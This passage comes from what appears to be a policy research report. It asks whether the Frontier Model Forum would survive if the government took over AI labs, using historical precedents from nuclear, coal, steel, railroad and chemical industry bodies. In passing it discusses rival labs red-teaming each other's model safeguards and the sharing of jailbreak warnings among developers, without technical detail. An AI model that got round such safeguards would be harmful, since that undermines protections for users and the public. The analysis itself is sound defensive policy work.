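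The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore for more than 50 years with government funding, and the two laboratories still reviewed each other's nuclear weapon designs. Researchers with the same employer can therefore give each other's work a serious independent review if they have separate managers, separate design teams and some reason to want the other side to be wrong. A merged AI program could keep two of the former labs as rivals in the same way, for example by having each try to break the safeguards on the other's models before release.

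This would replace much of the scrutiny that Forethought expects a merger to destroy. It would not help people outside the program, since the weapons laboratories' reviews were secret. It would also bring back some of the racing the merger was meant to end, because Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new weapons as well as to find faults in old ones.

### The Atomic Industrial Forum

The nuclear industry formed an association when private companies were about to enter the field. By 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had begun letting a few teams of utilities and manufacturers study its reactor data. In 1953 companies interested in atomic energy founded the Atomic Industrial Forum, with Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison as its first president. The next year Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under license.

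The Atomic Industrial Forum was closer to a trade association than to the Frontier Model Forum. It held conferences, passed information to companies new to the field, and paid for a Columbia University study of who should bear the cost of a reactor accident. Cisler also led the group of companies behind the reactor near Detroit, so he was not a neutral judge of reactor safety. The industry had no body to inspect its members' plants until INPO opened in 1979.

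The atomic case suggests that a state monopoly has little use for an industry association, while companies entering the field soon want one. But the comparison has an important weakness, because there was almost no private atomic industry in 1947 and the monopoly left few companies out. Thousands of companies would already be selling or using AI when a merged program began, and those outside it might want an association immediately.

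### Developers outside the program

No proposal would include every AI developer. Forethought's 2026 plan applies to training runs that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, ten times the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their models. Smaller developers could continue as before.

Many smaller developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They need early warnings more than the big labs do, because they cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. The government might also depend on these developers. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Energy Department is developing an open-weight science model with a company called Arcee, and that it expects developers who contribute their own models to document their training data and tests. This documentation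 is a small start on common safety practice.

Allied countries' labs would be in a more awkward position. Aschenbrenner wants to bring Britain into the project because Google DeepMind is there. Forethought's proposal lists the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members. France is not included, so its leading AI company, Mistral, would be outside the project unless France joined later. Because Canada would be a member, Cohere would need the project's approval for any very large training run. An American program might also refuse to tell either company about a flaw it had classified, even if their models shared it.

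Amazon and Microsoft could be partly inside the national program if the government took over only their AI labs. Their cloud businesses would still run other companies' models and would probably supply the program with computing. Because these businesses would see attacks on many customers, they would be valuable members of any group that shared warnings.

Companies that enter later might also need a safety body. Aschenbrenner expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over. Forethought has suggested that a merged project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let several companies adapt and sell models slightly behind its best. Those companies would especially need to cooperate. If twenty of them sold products based on the same model, a jailbreak that worked on one product might work on all of them, and each company would want to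 hear about it immediately.

These companies would need a successor to the Forum, or the Forum itself with different members. The Forum's membership rules might allow them to join. Its definition of a frontier model compares a model only with widely deployed ones, not with a secret government model, so a company well behind the program could still qualify. Amazon and Microsoft might also qualify by deploying other companies' models at scale. The Forum's budget is small enough for a few mid-sized companies to cover.

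The successor could probably keep comparing practices and publishing methods without the program's help. Sharing warnings would be harder. The program would have most of the best researchers and the most capable models, so it would usually discover new dangers first. Outside companies would depend on it to tell them, and it would decide what was secret. They might be reluctant to report their own flaws if the program also competed with them or advised the officials who regulated them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could pass unclassified warnings in both directions, provided the program did not control the center.

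## What decided whether industry bodies survived, and how that applies to the Forum

Industry bodies usually survived a government takeover if their members stayed separate or expected to separate again, and usually closed if the state permanently merged their largest members. The Forum would therefore probably survive most forms of state control short of a merger, although its confidential warnings could stop.

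Where one takeover affected several bodies differently, each has its own row in the table.

| Industry and body | Form of state control | Separate operators left | Temporary or permanent | Main function | Secrecy | What became of the body | What became of its safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war industries, 1917–18: industry committees | Compulsory orders, mostly by agreement | Thousands | Temporary | Advice, prices | Low | Dissolved, then re-formed privately | Little or none to begin with |
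| US railroads, 1917–20: Railroads' War Board | Federal operation, private ownership | One | Temporary | Running trains jointly | Low | Replaced by a federal agency | None of its own |
| US railroads, 1917–20: American Railway Association | Federal operation, private ownership | One | Temporary | Technical rules, explosives inspection | Low | Grew | Continued |
| British coal, 1947: Mining Association | State ownership, merged | One, plus very small mines | Permanent | Wages, lobbying | Low | Closed in 1954 | State bodies took over rescue and research |
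| British coal, 1947: research associations | State ownership, merged | One, plus outside users of coal | Permanent | Research | Low | Continued with state money | Little or none |
| British steel, 1951: Federation | State bought the shares | About 80 state-owned, 2,000 private | Widely expected to be temporary | Buying ore, statistics, lobbying | Low | Continued | Little or none |
| British steel, 1967: Federation | State ownership, merged | One very large, about 140 smaller | Permanent in intention | Buying ore, statistics, lobbying | Low | Closed within months | Little or none |
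| British steel, 1967: research association | State ownership, merged | One very large, about 140 smaller | Permanent in intention | Research | Low | Absorbed | Little or none |
| US atomic program, 1947–54 | State monopoly, run by contractors | One customer | Permanent in intention | No body existed until 1953 | High | None to close | Government advisers did it |
| Nuclear power: INPO and WANO | State owns some members | About 130 in WANO | Mostly permanent | Peer review | Confidential reports | Continues | Continues |
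| Chinese AI: Industry Alliance | State direction, some state ownership | Many | Permanent | Commitments, tests | Partial | Continues under a ministry's institute | Tests continue, but no channel for warnings |

### Four explanations

An industry body might last as long as there are separate operators to belong to it. That explains why WANO, China's Alliance and, in 1951, the steel federation carried on, why the war committees re-formed, and why the Railroads' War Board and the Mining Association did not last. But the American Railway Association grew while the government ran its members' trains, and the coal research associations kept going under one giant producer, partly because firms outside it used their work. The steel federation closed in 1967 even though about 140 private companies remained, and those companies set up a new association. The number of operators therefore seems to matter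 less than whether the biggest ones are still separate. The atomic contractors are a doubtful fit, because they were separate organizations but ran different plants for the same customer.

Technical work might outlast bargaining, since a new owner needs standards and research but has nobody left to bargain with. Coal fits this explanation well. On the railroads the technical groups thrived, but so did the owners' lobbying body, which had rent and the return of the lines to negotiate. The war committees that came back after 1917 openly represented sellers. Steel in 1967 went against the explanation, because the steel corporation absorbed the research association while the private firms formed a body to argue on their behalf. The other cases can't settle the matter, because technical and bargaining bodies both survived (steel in 1951, nuclear power), neither existed (the atomic program), or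 the one body did little bargaining (China).

The prospect of a return to private ownership clearly helped the American Railway Association and, in 1951, the steel federation survive. The lack of that prospect is consistent with the closure of industry bodies in coal and, in 1967, in steel, and with the atomic program having no association in its first years. But the government replaced the War Board, whose one job it had taken over, even though it had promised to return the railroads. Permanent state ownership has not driven nuclear operators out of WANO or state companies out of China's Alliance, and it did not end the coal research associations. The question of a return to private ownership did not arise in the war industries, because their firms kept their owners.

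Merger and permanence together explain more of the outcomes than either does alone. Where the state merged the main operators and had no plan to separate them, the industry body closed or never formed, except for the coal research associations. In the other cases, every body except the Railroads' War Board survived in some form.

Secrecy is the hardest of the four to test, because only the atomic program was very secret, and no industry body existed there for secrecy to affect. Four of the bodies in the table closed or lost their independence without any secrecy. The Atomic Industrial Forum was founded in 1953, just as the government was opening its reactor data, but private ownership of reactors was also on its way, so either could explain its founding. WANO is better evidence, since its reviewers visit Rosatom's power plants but not its weapons sites. Secrecy evidently keeps outsiders away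 from particular work, and may do so without ending the body they belong to.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than two exceptions in eleven rows suggests, because the rows come from only eight settings and bodies that went through the same takeover are not independent evidence. The rule was also drawn up after the outcomes were known. The cases were chosen by hand, largely because the bodies had left good records, so associations that vanished quietly are probably missing. Four yes-or-no explanations allow 16 combinations, and these cases cover only a few of them. Apart from the Chinese companies, none of these industries made software, and none made a secret product that a thief could copy in minutes.

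### When the body goes and the safety work stays

Safety work generally survived better than the organizations did. The state did not simply shut down an established safety service in any of these takeovers, even in coal, where the owners' association closed.

Continuity could also preserve a blind spot, as it did with the coal tips at Aberfan. A body can survive without doing the most useful part of its job, as China's Alliance has, with no common channel for warnings. The Forum could likewise publish reports every few months while its members did not share warnings with each other.

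### Does industry self-regulation improve safety?

The Forum's survival matters for safety only if bodies like it make their members safer. This is hard to measure in nuclear power because every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The best evidence comes from the US chemical industry, where some companies joined a voluntary program and many did not.

The chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care in October 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member of the association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much.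 Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside had to check. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which about 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

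Members were dirtier than similar firms when the program began, and their scores then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was modest, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were confident only that the program had not sped up members' improvement. They also found that non-members' annual cuts in toxic emissions were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' cuts were only about 2 points larger.

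*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a paper Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, identified two problems with these results. First, companies chose whether to join. The program would look less effective than it was if the companies that joined found pollution hardest to cut, and more effective if they were about to clean up anyway. Second, the output figures King and Lenox used to estimate plants' size in earlier years were unreliable, because a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

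To deal with the first problem, they looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For instance, if local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey led the whole company to join, Dow's Louisiana plant would also be in the program, whatever its own pollution. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so this was equivalent to losing about four years of progress. The early version found increases of only 7 to 9 percent in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some tests. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

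The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that joining reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

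A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had good reason to use what they learned about explosions. The Forum's jailbreak warnings are more like accident prevention, because a company that patches its model protects its own product and reputation. Delaying a profitable model because it might help someone make a weapon is more like cutting pollution, since most of the benefit goes to the public. On this evidence, the Forum is more likely to help companies patch models than to help them delay releases.

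The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but this does not seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results are a reason for caution about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would rely on certified auditors.

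Members did benefit from the program. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that they had fewer planned workplace safety inspections, which were possibly also more lenient. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry had organized itself. The American Chemistry Council, which sponsors the program, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that members' sulfur oxide emissions intensity has fallen 39 percent since 2017, but this compares members only with their own past, so it can't show how much the program contributed.

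King and Lenox suspected that what was missing was punishment by well-informed outsiders. INPO twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King's summary of his research, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), says that effective programs rely on outside pressure and often on independent checks. The certification studies suggest that independent checks do little without outside pressure.

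### The Forum while the labs stay separate

The Forum has even less power over its members than Responsible Care had, because it has published no code they must follow. A voluntary accord would not change that, but licensing could. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He also proposed a 60- to 90-day pause before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one.

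A regulator with those powers would give the Forum's guidance some force, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for INPO. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that officials might go easier on companies because they are members. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. His objection would be stronger if regulators also inspected Forum members less strictly.

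A minority state shareholding would probably affect the Forum least, since the steel federation lasted for years alongside a large company that the state owned outright. Compulsory orders would probably give industry bodies more work, as they did in 1917. The Forum would still do better to leave the bargaining to a separate trade association.

If the government owned several labs and ran them separately, the Forum could continue, as WANO does with its state-owned members. But a government that owned both OpenAI and Anthropic could order them to exchange warnings, and they would then need the Forum only to reach companies the government did not own.

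### When one member belongs to the state

If the government nationalized only OpenAI and OpenAI then left the Forum, the other five members could easily replace its dues. If members paid equal dues, OpenAI's share of the Forum's 2025 revenue would have been about $500,000, so replacing it would have taken about $100,000 more from each of the others.

The difficulty is sharing information. Each of the six members can warn the other five, which makes 30 one-way channels. If the government nationalized OpenAI, ten of these would begin or end at a state lab, and the other 20 could continue as before. If it nationalized three members instead, six channels would link private companies to each other, six would link state labs to each other, and 18 would run between the two groups. The Forum would then mostly be a channel between the government and private companies, which its members designed the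 agreement to avoid.

Even if OpenAI were the only state-owned member, warnings would probably flow unevenly. Private companies would hesitate to warn OpenAI, and officials might classify what OpenAI wanted to tell them. Passing a private company's warning to a regulator would break the agreement, but the sender might never find out. The government could also be tempted to collect warnings from OpenAI's rivals and send none back. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists free riding among the main challenges for self-regulation programs, and a state lab could always cite secrecy as the reason for its silence.

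The private members could respond by leaving OpenAI out of sensitive warnings, which the agreement already allows. That would be easy, but a jailbreak they didn't share could still do harm through OpenAI's models. It would be better for the Forum's staff to remove the sender's name before passing the warning on. This would work for a jailbreak that affected several companies' models, since any of them could have found it. It would not work if Anthropic wanted to warn the others about a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model, because only Anthropic could have sent that warning. In that case, members would need a law that stopped regulators from using a warning against its sender.

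The rest of the Forum's work would be easier to protect. OpenAI's biologists could keep attending the working groups, and its engineers could use the jailbreak ratings. The other members might want OpenAI's representative on the Forum's board to leave the room when they discussed how to deal with the government, since that person would answer to it.

Members that answered to different governments would have a harder problem. If Britain directed Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and the US owned OpenAI, either government could forbid a warning that the other wanted sent. Even allies can restrict each other's access at short notice. thezvi reported in *AI #188*, a newsletter from around the start of October 2026, that the White House was cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, and two issues later, in *AI #190*, that the institute had regained access.

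WANO kept both its Russian and Ukrainian members by letting Ukraine's operator move from the Moscow centre to the Paris one. The Forum could let members choose separate groups for warnings while they continued to work together on published methods. But it has only six members, so the companies in each group might find it simpler to sign agreements with each other directly.
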